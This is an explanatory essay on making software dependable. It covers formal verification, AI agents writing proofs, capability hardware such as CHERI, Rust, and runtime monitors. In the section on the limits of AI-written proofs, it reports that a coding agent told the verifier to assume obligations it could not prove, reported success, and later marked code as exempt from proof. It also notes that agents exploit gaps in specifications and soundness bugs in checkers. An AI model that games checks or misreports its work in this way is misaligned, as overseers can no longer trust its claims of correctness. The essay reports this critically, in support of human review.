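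Csmith also found bugs in CompCert. Six wrong-code bugs were in the part that first reads the program, which had not been proved correct at the time. Two more arose because CompCert's description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number, although the next tool in the chain caught the bad output. Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's proved middle stage, which rearranges programs to make them faster, after about six years of processor time. The corresponding stages of GCC and LLVM contained 49 and 75 of the bugs found in those compilers.

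Knight and Leveson's students wrote separate versions of a program that often failed together, but in this experiment Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. They suggest that most compiler bugs lie in internal steps that differ between compilers. This is encouraging for designers who use several versions of a program, at least where failures are common enough to measure.

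### Where proved systems still failed

Programs that keep copies of data on several computers are hard to get right, partly because messages can arrive late, twice or never. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three such programs that had machine-checked proofs.

| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
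|---|---|---|
| Code joining the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | One did not ensure that the system carried out each request exactly once |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is impressive because they spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for such bugs. They also checked known bugs in mature systems without proofs, and many of those were protocol bugs. Alquraan and colleagues similarly found that many of the failures in their study of network partitions resulted from flawed designs.

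Almost all the bugs were in a few hundred lines at the edge of the proof, where the programmers had assumed something untrue about what lay outside it. One system's designers, for example, assumed a reliable network but sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. The researchers then built tests aimed only at these edges, and the tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The three systems were research prototypes, so the number of bugs may not be typical, but their location matches the experience with seL4 and CompCert.

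### How AI changes the cost

For decades, proofs on this scale were impractical for almost everyone. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, published in July 2026, attributes this to the need to write them by hand. In the experiments it reports, a general coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote complete proofs of individual lemmas without special tooling. Proof suits AI unusually well because the checker rejects a wrong proof and the model tries again, so its mistakes do little harm.

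Language models have quickly become better at formal verification. In the DafnyBench benchmark, a model must restore the hints that a verification tool needs to check a program. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that the best score rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent in 2025. The same study tested a harder task, writing both a program and its proof from a specification. Models solved 82.2 percent of the problems in Dafny, whose tools find many proof steps automatically, but only 26.8 percent in Lean, where the model has to write more of the proof.

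Whole projects are harder than single problems. In *Vero* (2026), agents working on complete collections of code fully solved the task in 82 of 344 runs. People working closely with agents have achieved more. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes 77,700 lines of security software, including encryption and secure messaging, written almost entirely by agents. The verification tool proved 49,280 separate conditions about this code. One encryption module took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer needed six weeks for similar work, about 40 times as long. The ratio falls to about 20 when time for review and for building up the agent's instructions is included. This is a single comparison. For most of the software, the proofs establish only that the program will not crash or misuse memory, not that it computes the right answer.

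The most ambitious result is a theorem about the machine code of xv6, a small operating system kernel that universities use for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved it in 102 days, with Claude Code writing the proofs. The two researchers spent at most about seven person-months on the work. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each of the kernel's 6,657 lines of code.

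The xv6 proof also covers difficulties that the original seL4 proof avoided. It allows for eight processor cores running at once, interruptions while the kernel is working, and a power cut at any moment. It doesn't rely on the compiler being correct, because it is about the bytes the compiler produced. The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash it. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) notes that successful proofs have usually been for programs designed from the start to make proof easier. Most of the xv6 code was written without verification in mind, so this proof is a considerable advance.

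The two researchers still designed the overall method and many of the intermediate specifications, and they wrote instructions to the agents that ran to about three times the length of their paper. They did not have to read the proofs, but the theorem needed careful reading. It covers safety, meaning that the system never does anything forbidden. It does not guarantee that the system will keep making progress, and it does not cover leaks of data from one program to another.

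AI has also made unproved code cheaper to write. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It could build Linux, but nobody had proved it correct. If agents write code faster than they prove it correct, the proved share of the world's software could shrink even as proofs become easier to produce.

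### The limits of an AI-written proof

In one of the first large demonstrations, ten agents wrote and verified a Lean version of zlib, a widely used data compression program. One of their main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 attempt to break the program. Another agent, which did not know about the proofs, ran the program on more than 105 million test inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the program's own code, a remarkable result for software of this kind. But it crashed the part that reads archive files, for which nobody had written theorems. It also found an overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code beneath every Lean program. When a program requested an enormous block of memory, the runtime added a few bytes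 for its own use, and the sum wrapped round to a small number. This is the same kind of fault as the robot's, and the proofs could not reveal it because they assumed the runtime was correct.

### Proving a theorem and choosing the right one

The zlib theorem would also be true of two programs that returned their input unchanged, because the data would come back intact even though the files would be no smaller. To rule out such programs, somebody has to think of them and state another theorem. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem it proves is the one users need.

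AI makes this problem more pressing, because an agent will use whatever freedom the specification leaves. In the *Vero* tests, some agents replaced an algorithm that was difficult to verify with a simpler one that met the same specification. That is legitimate if the specification contains everything the user cares about. In *AxDafny* (2026), agents produced verified programs for 127 of 200 easy and medium programming problems, but only 38 of those programs passed the problems' ordinary tests. The others gave no wrong answers but ran out of time or memory, which the specifications did not limit. Translating the programs into Python, a fairly slow language, may have contributed.

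Philipp gives an example with worse consequences, in which an agent writing a secure connection program put two items in the wrong order when calculating the encryption keys. The program passed every proof obligation because none of them covered the order. It appeared to connect to OpenSSH, an established program that followed the standard, but OpenSSH couldn't read the first encrypted message. In a different module, the agent wrote an encoding step that was correct only for the smallest setting. The proof didn't reveal this error either, but standard test cases for the larger settings did.

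The agent could also reduce what it had to prove. When it failed to prove some obligations, it told the tool to assume them and reported success. After Philipp's instructions forbade this, the agent marked pieces of code as exempt from proof. A person had to catch this, since some exemptions were legitimate. Kaashoek and Zeldovich face less of this risk because their final theorem has to follow from the stated model of the machine, whatever the agents wrote in between.

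These examples suggest a division of work in which agents write the program and the proof, while people concentrate on the specification and test the finished product against programs that somebody else wrote. People then have less to read, but the specification is the most difficult part, and a reviewer may not notice that something is missing from it.

### Explicit claims backed by evidence

The US National Research Council argued for a similar shift of attention in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), long before AI could write proofs. The report recommends that developers produce direct evidence about each system rather than rely on having followed approved practices. It summarises this approach as explicit claims, evidence and expertise.

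An explicit claim states a property, the level of confidence in it, and the assumptions about the surroundings on which it depends. The Council wanted claims like "No patient receives more than the prescribed dose, provided that staff calibrate the beam every morning" rather than "This radiotherapy machine is reliable", which is too vague. The evidence forms a dependability case, an argument that the property follows from the design and the assumptions. Developers can support it with proof, tests and other analysis. As a rule of thumb, the Council wanted reviewing a case to cost no more than a tenth as much as constructing it.

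Daniel Jackson, who chaired the study, explains in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* why the claim should be about the world and not about signals inside the machine. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its software was supposed to prevent the pilots from using reverse thrust in the air. In Jackson's simplified account, the requirement was to block reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning. The aircraft skimmed over the water, so the wheels did not turn, and the software kept reverse thrust off, as required, while the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. A proof that the program met this requirement would have succeeded. If the claim had been about whether the aircraft was on the ground, a reviewer might have asked whether the wheels always turn when an aircraft lands.

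The Council did not insist on proof, and it accepted that the cost might sometimes be too high. In that case, it said, developers should promise less and build a simpler system, or perhaps not build it. It also left the choice of methods to experts. This makes its approach flexible but dependent on reviewers who can recognise a weak argument.

Proof can supply evidence that testing cannot. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler, 1991) describes a hypothetical flight computer with five processors, each of which breaks down about once in 100,000 hours. The designers want at most a one-in-a-billion chance that the whole computer fails. To show this by experiment, they would have to break processors deliberately more than a million times and watch the computer recover, which would take almost two years at one test a minute. If they prove that the design survives any single breakdown, they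 don't need this experiment. They still have to measure how often processors break, but that is much easier.

Johnson and Butler, who worked at NASA, then treat a proved design as free of faults when they calculate reliability. But they admit that a proof can rest on false assumptions or incomplete requirements, or pass because of a fault in the checker. It may be better to put a number on that doubt. Suppose an assessor sees one chance in 1,000 that the proof is wrong in a way that matters, and believes that the system would then fail once in 10,000 hours. The expected failure rate is

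1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000 per hour

This is the threshold of ultra-reliability, although it is still 100 times the target for catastrophic failures in aviation. Testers could support the second figure with about 30,000 failure-free hours. The first figure is a matter of judgement, like the 99 percent confidence in a "possibly perfect" backup. Together, a proof and a test of moderate length can therefore support a much stronger claim than either could alone, provided the test resembles real use.

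### Extending proof to the physical world

All these proofs stop at the edge of the computer. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to continue them into the world outside. Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may concern probabilities. If M is the set of worlds that the model allows, the verifier might show that

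P(harm in world w) ≤ ε for every w in M

where ε is a very small number that people have chosen in advance.

The delivery robot illustrates what such a proof would involve. Suppose it travels at v metres a second, takes 0.2 seconds to react, and can slow down by a metres a second every second. Its stopping distance is

0.2v + v²/(2a)

At 10 metres a second with a = 5, the robot needs 12 metres to stop. If it can always see 15 metres ahead, the verifier can prove that it will stop before it reaches anything standing still. But on ice a might be 1, and the robot would then need 52 metres. The proof would still be valid for the model, but it would not guarantee that the robot stops in time on that street.

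The designers could replace the single value with a range and require a proof for every a of 1 or more. They would not have to list ice, wet leaves or spilt oil, because the proof would hold for anything that left the wheels with that much grip, including causes nobody had imagined. This partly answers the fourth premise of the case against conventional development, that some situations lie outside every specification. However, with 15 metres of visibility, the robot would have to keep below about 19 kilometres an hour everywhere. A range also helps only with quantities that the designers included in the model. The proof would not cover a person who steps out from behind a parked van unless somebody had put moving people into the model.

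Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that such guarantees apply to symbols, not to the physical world. A proof about a real machine needs accurate data about its initial state and surroundings, which are often impossible to collect in enough detail. The most worrying dangers from advanced AI, such as its effects on human biology or society, are also the hardest to model. Anyone can recheck a proof about software, but a proof about a physical machine is worth little unless inspectors keep confirming that the machine still matches its description.

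Defenders reply that they are not promising certainty. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered critics in a 2025 essay, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Defenders argue that a guarantee is always relative to a model, as it is when engineers certify a bridge, and that a stated model is easier to criticise than a developer's unstated beliefs. The model can include uncertainty and need cover only what matters for a particular task, such as balancing an electricity grid. If observations stop matching the model, the system can hand control to a simpler backup.

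This is a good defence of the method for well-understood machines doing limited jobs. It is weaker for a general AI agent on the internet, where nobody has a usable model of how people will respond. Even good models contain mistakes. While proving their theorem about xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the standard formal description of the RISC-V processor, even though people designed that processor to behave predictably. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project to verify a robot arm that would capture debris in space. It had 20 requirements, and some that seemed to hold in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. Farrell and colleagues consider assuring autonomous systems an unresolved problem.

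The main attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. It originally planned to develop mathematical tools for world models and specifications, train specialised AI systems to use them, and test the results in real industries. In late 2025 the agency decided against a large grant for the specialised AI and put more emphasis on the mathematical tools, which it wanted to make useful for more purposes. The change is reasonable because general models can already write proofs, but it postpones the harder question of whether anyone can build world models good enough for the guarantee to matter.

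### Parnas's objections after four decades

Parnas's objection about size is much weaker now than in 1985, when the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. seL4's proof now covers about 10,000 lines, and two people did comparable work on xv6 in months. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a small system that one person directing AI agents produced in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design, with a stated degree of verification for each layer. But these systems are much smaller than those that most people use. At xv6's ratio of 240 lines of proof for every line of code, a system of 40 million lines would need nearly ten billion lines of proof. That is over 700 times the length of the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic produced in Lean. Nobody has shown that the effort would stay in proportion to size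 as systems grow.

Parnas's objection about missing specifications still holds almost entirely. Programmers can now write precise specifications for kernels, compilers and encryption, because people agree on what these should do. They cannot write one for a component that recognises pedestrians, because nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in terms of the numbers a camera produces. Parnas also doubted that a proof could allow for unknown hardware failures. The xv6 theorem allows for sudden loss of power but assumes that the processor otherwise works as described, so it would not cover the flipped bits that specialists suspected in the JetBlue incident.

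Trust in the proofs themselves has grown less steadily. Proof checkers removed most of the worry that a long argument might contain a human error, and some systems can pass their proofs to a second, much smaller checker. But *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that in July 2026 both Lean's own checker and an independent one accepted a false proof. The developers had a fix ready a day after somebody identified the fault. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a Lean bug that let a very short false proof of the theorem appear valid. De Moura expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs".

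A fault of this kind rarely matters when a person is trying to prove something true, because only unusual input triggers it. It matters more when an agent is searching for anything the checker will accept. Kaashoek and Zeldovich first used the checker Rocq and have since transferred their whole proof to Lean, so a fault would have to affect both checkers to mislead them. Once a faulty checker is corrected, its users can also rerun their old proofs to see which ones fail.

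## Rebuilding hardware, languages and operating systems to contain faults

Proofs cover only a small part of the software that people use, so most systems will contain unproved code for a long time. Another approach is to assume that some components will be faulty and try to stop a fault in one from corrupting the others. Such damage spreads easily on an ordinary computer. For example, if a delivery robot's software writes past the end of a camera image in memory, it may overwrite the speed limit used by the braking code.

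Suppose a braking program fails by itself once in 10 million hours and shares a computer with 20 other programs, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours. Let c be the share of those other failures that also disable the brakes. The brakes then fail at an hourly rate of

1/10,000,000 + c × 20/10,000

If c is 1 percent, the brakes fail about once in 50,000 hours, and perfecting the braking program would make almost no difference. Engineers would have to reduce c to 1 in 20,000 for the other programs to cause no more brake failures than the braking program does.

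### PSOS and unforgeable tokens

Neumann argued that a system is only as trustworthy as the layers beneath it, and he was working on containment long before he started the Risks Forum. In 1973 his group at SRI began to design the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS). *The foundations of a provably secure operating system (PSOS)* (Feiertag and Neumann, 1979) describes a design in which a program can use a file, device or piece of memory only by presenting a capability for it. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies one object and lists what its holder may do with it.

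The design has only two operations on capabilities. One creates a capability for a new object, with every right switched on. The other makes a copy that can never have more rights than the original:

rights of the copy = rights of the original ∩ mask

The mask is a list of rights, and ∩ keeps only the rights that appear in both lists. If a navigation program can read, change and delete a map, it can apply a mask containing only "read" to make a capability that lets the camera program read the map but not change or delete it.

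To prevent forgery, the hardware marks each capability with a tag, a hidden bit that programs cannot set. A program could write the same numbers into memory, but they would be useless without the tag.

Nobody ever proved that the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) was secure. Neumann and Feiertag explain in *PSOS Revisited* that the team wrote formal specifications for the system's 17 layers but did only some simple illustrative proofs. They repeat a remark credited to the computer scientist Butler Lampson, "Capability systems are the way of the future, and always will be." They attribute the neglect of capabilities partly to the market, since manufacturers had to stay close to the mainstream and few customers demanded real security.

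The main rival idea was to put everything essential to security into a small kernel. Feiertag and Neumann were sceptical of this in 1979 because the kernels of the time were still quite large. seL4 later combined the two ideas. It is small enough to prove correct and, according to the seL4 white paper, uses capabilities to control which programs can access which resources.

### One memory access on a CHERI processor

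Neumann and Watson's 2010 paper *Capabilities Revisited* announced a joint project by SRI and the University of Cambridge to revive capabilities. The project produced CHERI, a set of additions to existing processor designs. Neumann said in *Securing the Risk*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, that the joint work drew heavily on PSOS.

Programs find their data through pointers, which are numbers that give an address in memory. In C and C++, the languages of most operating systems, a program can calculate almost any number and use it as a pointer. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities. Watson, Chisnall and colleagues (2024), in *CHERI*, list the parts:

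- an address, as in an ordinary pointer
- bounds, which limit the range of addresses that the program may reach through this capability
- permissions, such as reading, writing or running the contents as code
- a one-bit tag, out of the program's reach, which marks the capability as valid

On a 64-bit processor, the first three parts take 128 bits, twice the size of an ordinary pointer.

Suppose a robot's program stores 100 distance readings of four bytes each, starting at address 1,000. The program receives a capability that covers addresses 1,000 to 1,399 and permits reading and writing. Programmers usually count from zero, so reading number i begins at address

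1,000 + 4i

Now a fault makes the program fetch reading number 100, although the last one is number 99. The processor finds that the tag is valid and the permissions allow reading, but the requested bytes, at addresses 1,400 to 1,403, are out of bounds. It therefore blocks the access and raises a trap, a signal that interrupts the program and passes control to the operating system. An ordinary processor would return whatever was at those addresses, and the robot might treat it as a distance.

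The program cannot bypass the check by editing the capability. It can narrow the bounds or give up permissions, but trying to widen either clears the tag, as does writing ordinary data over part of the capability. According to CTSRD-CHERI's *Architectural rules for capability use*, every valid capability must derive from another valid one and cannot exceed it, except when switching between protected areas. This applies the PSOS rule about copies to every pointer in a program.

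Bounds do not stop a program from using memory it has already freed. Another part of the program may now be using the same addresses, so an access through the old capability can be within bounds but reach the wrong data. CHERI systems can handle this by revocation. They quarantine the freed memory, search for capabilities that still point to it, clear their tags, and only then allow the memory to be reused.

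### How much CHERI stops

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, manually classified 439 known vulnerabilities in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels and judged which ones CHERI would block. For a subset in device drivers, they also compared CHERI with the memory-safe language Rust.

| Vulnerabilities | CHERI without revocation | CHERI with revocation | Rust |
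|---|---|---|---|
| All 439 | 35% | 61% | no estimate |
| Linux drivers | 38% | 70% | 84% |

The lower CHERI figures apply today, because the CHERI version of the FreeBSD kernel does not yet revoke capabilities to its own memory. A kernel may allocate and release memory for every network packet, and Li and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether revoking capabilities that often is practical. However, CHERI would stop the most dangerous kinds of flaw, which let an attacker read or overwrite memory and take control of the machine.

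Estimates for other software are similar. In a study cited by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, Microsoft estimated that CHERI would reliably stop about two thirds of the company's critical memory-safety vulnerabilities.

### Speed, porting and the state of the hardware

The slowdown depends heavily on the program. Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, ran databases on Morello, an experimental CHERI processor made by Arm. Redis, which spends much of its time on other work, slowed by about 5 percent. LevelDB slowed by 53 percent, partly because capabilities take up twice as much of the processor's fast memory as ordinary pointers. The highest overhead in the small tests was 858 percent, for a queue shared between two tasks.

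The larger overheads could make a controller miss its deadline. If a braking calculation takes 7 milliseconds and must finish within 10, a 5 percent overhead raises it to 7.35 milliseconds, but a 53 percent overhead raises it to 10.7, which is too late. Morello was a first experiment, and later processors may have lower overheads.

Arm's memory tagging is a less demanding alternative that is already on sale. It gives each 16-byte block of memory, and each pointer, one of 16 possible labels, and the processor checks that they match. It slowed the databases tested by about 10 percent or less. But if the labels are random, a stray pointer has about one chance in 16 of carrying the right one, so some errors go undetected.

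Adapting software to CHERI usually requires few changes. Watson and colleagues report that a large collection of desktop software needed changes to only 0.02 percent of its lines. According to Jenkinson (2024), the web server nginx needed changes to 118 of its 139,804 lines, while operating system kernels need changes to 1 or 2 percent of theirs. Li and colleagues found that converting the core of the FreeBSD kernel took seven months, although CHERI work on FreeBSD had begun in 2013.

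The number of lines changed can understate how hard it is to move software to CHERI, though. Meignan--Masson and colleagues changed fewer than 200 of the 281,000 lines in Redis, but they could not move MySQL, a database of about 4 million lines, because it depends on the encryption library OpenSSL, which had no suitable CHERI version.

Hardware has arrived later than its designers hoped. Arm's Morello boards reached developers in January 2022, according to Senki's *In Tribute to Peter G. Neumann (1932–2026)* (2026). In 2024 Watson and colleagues expected commercial products within 18 months, and one company, SCI Semiconductor, planned to ship chips late that year. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), written by one of SCI's founders, announced the first batch of ICENI chips in March 2026. ICENI is a microcontroller, a small computer for devices such as sensors and industrial controls.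 By September SCI had orders worth over £2 million and government contracts worth £7.7 million, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory safe chips* (2026).

CHERI is still a research technology for larger machines. The version for RISC-V, an open processor design, was a draft in May 2026, according to LLVM's *[RISC-V][MC] Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026), and the CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Roadmap for Linux* describes planned support. A manufacturer might therefore use CHERI in a small brake controller within a few years, but could not yet buy a CHERI processor for a driverless car's main computer.

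### How Rust rejects memory errors

Rust's compiler checks a program's source code before the program runs. Every piece of data has exactly one owner, and the program releases the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the data through references. At any moment, the data can have either many read-only references or a single reference that can change it, and no reference may outlast the data.

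These three lines break the rules:

```
let first = &obstacles[0];
obstacles.push(new_obstacle);
brake_for(first);
```

The first line borrows the first obstacle in a list. The second adds another obstacle, and if the list is full, the program moves the whole list to a larger area of memory and releases the old one. The third line would then base its braking on whatever data now occupies the old memory. A C++ compiler would normally accept the equivalent program, which might work in every test where the list had spare room. The Rust compiler rejects it because the second line changes the list while a reference to it is still in use.

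Some errors depend on values known only when the program runs, such as the position of a reading in a list. Rust checks the position at that point, as CHERI does, and normally stops the task if it is out of range.

Rust programmers sometimes need operations that the compiler cannot check, such as controlling a device directly or calling code written in C. They put these operations in blocks marked "unsafe" and take responsibility for them. In December 2025 Linux developers recorded the first official vulnerability in the kernel's Rust code. The programmers had assumed that no other task would change a list while an unsafe block was removing an item from it. When another task did, the kernel could crash.

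A mistake in an unsafe block can also corrupt data that the safe code uses. Li and colleagues note that in a Rust kernel such a flaw could let an attacker write anywhere in memory, whereas CHERI would usually confine the damage to the bounds of one capability. The two methods therefore work well together, because Rust prevents most errors and CHERI limits the harm from the rest.

### Faults that memory safety does not prevent

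Neither approach can detect a wrong calculation on the right data. The Patriot's clock error, Boeing's reliance on one sensor and Waymo's conflicting rules about school buses involved no forbidden use of memory. Li and colleagues list other kernel faults that CHERI misses, including memory that a program never releases, deliberate emergency stops and logic errors. Rust can prevent some of these, but it cannot check whether a program does what it is meant to do. Some security flaws depend on how programmers design the services that other programs call. CHERIoT (2026) gives the example of path traversal, in which an attacker supplies a file name that leads outside the intended folder.

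Memory errors are a much larger share of security problems than of ordinary bugs. Microsoft and Google have attributed about 70 percent of their security vulnerabilities to them. Meignan--Masson and colleagues used an AI model to classify 87,934 bug reports and vulnerabilities from seven databases, and only 7.8 percent were classified as memory errors. That figure is rough, because nobody checked the model's labels against a reliable sample and a case counted only if three separate readings agreed. But these limitations alone are unlikely to explain a ninefold difference.

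A likely reason is that attackers look for memory errors, which can give them control of a machine, while ordinary users run into every kind of fault. Memory safety should therefore improve an autonomous system's resistance to attack more than its everyday reliability. It does not help in situations that no specification covers.

### A helicopter with an intruder on board

The best-known test of isolation in an autonomous vehicle came from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA started in 2012. Its vehicles included a small quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

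The helicopter had a flight-control computer and a mission computer, which handled the camera and communication with the ground. Engineers put seL4 on the mission computer and divided the software into partitions, one of which ran the camera software on Linux. seL4 gave each partition capabilities for its own memory and for a few approved channels to other partitions. A fault in Linux could therefore disrupt the camera, but it could not give the software access to the rest of the computer.

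DARPA hired a red team of professional hackers to attack the result. In 2015 the team received full control of the Linux partition, far more access than an outside attacker would normally start with, and had six weeks to break out of it. They failed to break out or to disrupt the helicopter's flight. In February 2017 the helicopter flew in Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard, while under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. The attacks compromised some components, but the helicopter completed its flight safely.

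Six weeks without a break-out would be weak evidence by itself, since a flaw can go unnoticed for years. It is more convincing together with the proof of seL4, which covers attacks the red team never tried. The engineers also left much of the old software in place, so isolation can improve an existing system without a complete rewrite.

Isolation still depends on engineers choosing the right channels. If the navigation program accepts obstacle reports from the camera partition, a faulty camera program can use that approved channel to report an empty sky, and seL4 will deliver the message correctly. Partitions also share the processor, so engineers must guarantee each one enough time to meet its deadlines. The red team did not test how the helicopter would handle an unfamiliar situation.

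### The cost of replacing existing code

Existing foundations are hard to replace because they are so large and widely used. Linux has more than 40 million lines of code, nearly all in C. Meignan--Masson and colleagues call rewriting a mature database "often prohibitively costly", and Neumann concluded in 2009 that market forces seemed inadequate to produce highly trustworthy components for critical systems. A company that rewrites working code pays for the work immediately and risks introducing new faults, while much of the benefit goes to others.

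AI may speed up the move to memory safety. In *Memory Safety at Scale*, a talk to the CHERI community, Rebert (2026) suggested "2060?" as a possible completion date, which might become "2035?" if AI made software development 10 to 100 times as fast. The wait would then fall from 34 years to nine, a factor of less than four. This smaller speedup is plausible because people must still test the new code, certify it where necessary, and replace old devices.

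CRUST-Bench, a 2025 test of AI translation, used 100 C projects. The best model, OpenAI's o1, translated only 15 of them into safe, working Rust at the first attempt. Models have improved greatly since then. In December 2025 Galen Hunt, a senior Microsoft engineer, announced a goal of removing all C and C++ from the company's software by 2030, with one engineer translating a million lines a month. He later described this as a research project. At that pace, 40 engineers could translate Linux in a month, but the pace is a target, and nobody has shown that the translated code would be dependable.

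The main difficulty in translating C to Rust is that C programs do not record which part of the program owns each piece of memory. A line-by-line translation therefore tends to produce Rust that is full of unsafe blocks and hardly safer than the original. To produce safer code, the translator has to work out the ownership and often rearrange the program.

Unlike people who write new software, translators can check their work by running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing the answers. But the comparison covers only the inputs they try, and the AI-written version of the Linux tool `make` passed all its own tests before it failed on real software.

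Companies can make these changes gradually, as Google did by changing the language of Android's new code. Engineers can also rewrite the components most exposed to attack, recompile others for CHERI, and isolate the rest as HACMS did. This plan is realistic for a new vehicle, but it is much less useful for a machine with a 20-year life and a processor that nobody will replace.

### When a trap stops a moving machine

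*Two Stories for "What is CHERI?"* compares how a program with a memory error behaves on two systems. On OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the program ran to completion even though it had written past the end of its memory. On a CHERI machine, a trap stopped it at the error. A bank would much prefer the second result, because restarting a program is easier than finding corrupted accounts. The choice is harder for a vehicle, because a steering program that stops may be more dangerous than one that continues with a slightly wrong value.

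The first flight of Ariane 5 shows how much harm halting on an error can do. Both guidance units shut down because of an error in a calculation that the rocket no longer needed, so continuing with a wrong number would probably have done no harm.

Memory-safe software can fail in a similar way. On 18 November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, disrupted many of them for hours. According to the company, a file used to detect automated visitors had grown beyond the 200 entries that a Rust program had allocated memory for. The program detected the problem but treated it as unrecoverable and stopped. In a carelessly written C program, the extra entries might have overwritten other data, which could have been worse or gone unnoticed.

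Whether a trap makes a vehicle safer depends on two probabilities. It helps if

P(harm | the program stops) < P(harm | the program continues with corrupted data)

Stopping is clearly better when an attacker has caused the error, because the attacker can choose what the corrupted program does next. For accidental errors, whether stopping is better depends on the component. If the passengers' music player stops, nothing dangerous happens, while letting it continue might corrupt something else. If the steering program stops at 100 kilometres an hour, the first probability could be close to one unless something else takes over.

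Isolation makes the objection much weaker, because a trap then needs to stop only one component. The system software for CHERIoT, the design behind the ICENI chip, divides programs into compartments. Programmers can have a compartment recover or restart after a trap while the others keep running. Without such an arrangement, a trap inside a kernel can still stop the whole machine. CHERI would have caught CrowdStrike's faulty program slightly earlier than Windows did, as it read past the end of its list, but the computers would probably still have crashed.

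Restarting works best when the error came from a rare coincidence of timing. If the cause is still there, as the file was on CrowdStrike customers' computers, the restarted component will fail again. A vehicle therefore also needs a way to keep control that does not run the same program on the same input.

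## Monitoring, stopping and recovering during operation

A machine that encounters an unanticipated situation has to stay safe until somebody can work out what went wrong. Some engineers therefore accept that such situations will happen and propose preparing responses in advance to limit the harm. They are answering the fifth premise of the case against conventional development, that repair comes too late.

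### A simple controller behind a complex one

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex architecture so that engineers could add new software to running systems without endangering them. It combines a complex controller that performs well but cannot be fully verified, a simple controller that has been verified, and a runtime monitor that switches to the simple controller while recovery is still possible.

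*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with an example that combines two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program runs first. A small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks in a single pass that they are in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The combination therefore always sorts correctly, even if the fast program is faulty.

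A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no quick way to tell whether it is the right one. The monitor therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. If it could, the monitor lets the command through, even a poor one. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated control software and a secondary controller based on the much older Boeing 747. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

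Engineers still have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults they have assumed. Isolation like seL4's helps with the first requirement. Once they have verified all three, they can change the complex controller without repeating the safety proof. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) warn in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the simple part's protection should add to some existing confidence in the complex controller, not replace it. Littlewood and Rushby's argument about a "possibly perfect" second channel is one way to quantify confidence in the two together.

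### A braking monitor and its assumption about friction

Hobbs and colleagues point out that when a car is two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles an hour, it has not crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. A monitor must therefore keep the car out of every state in which a crash is inevitable. It can do this by comparing the distance to the obstacle with the car's stopping distance, using the same formula as for the delivery robot.

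At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 7.5 metres before the brakes act and another 18.75 metres before it stops, or about 26 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor has to apply the brakes when the gap is about 28 metres. It needs no information about why the complex controller has failed to brake. The cause might be a software fault, a dazzled camera or an obstacle unlike anything in the training data.

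On ice the same brakes might manage only 1.5 m/s², and the car would then need about 83 metres to stop. A monitor that still assumed 6 m/s² would start braking 28 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 13 metres a second, only slightly slower than before braking. As with the robot, the proof would still be valid for the model, but it would not apply to the icy road.

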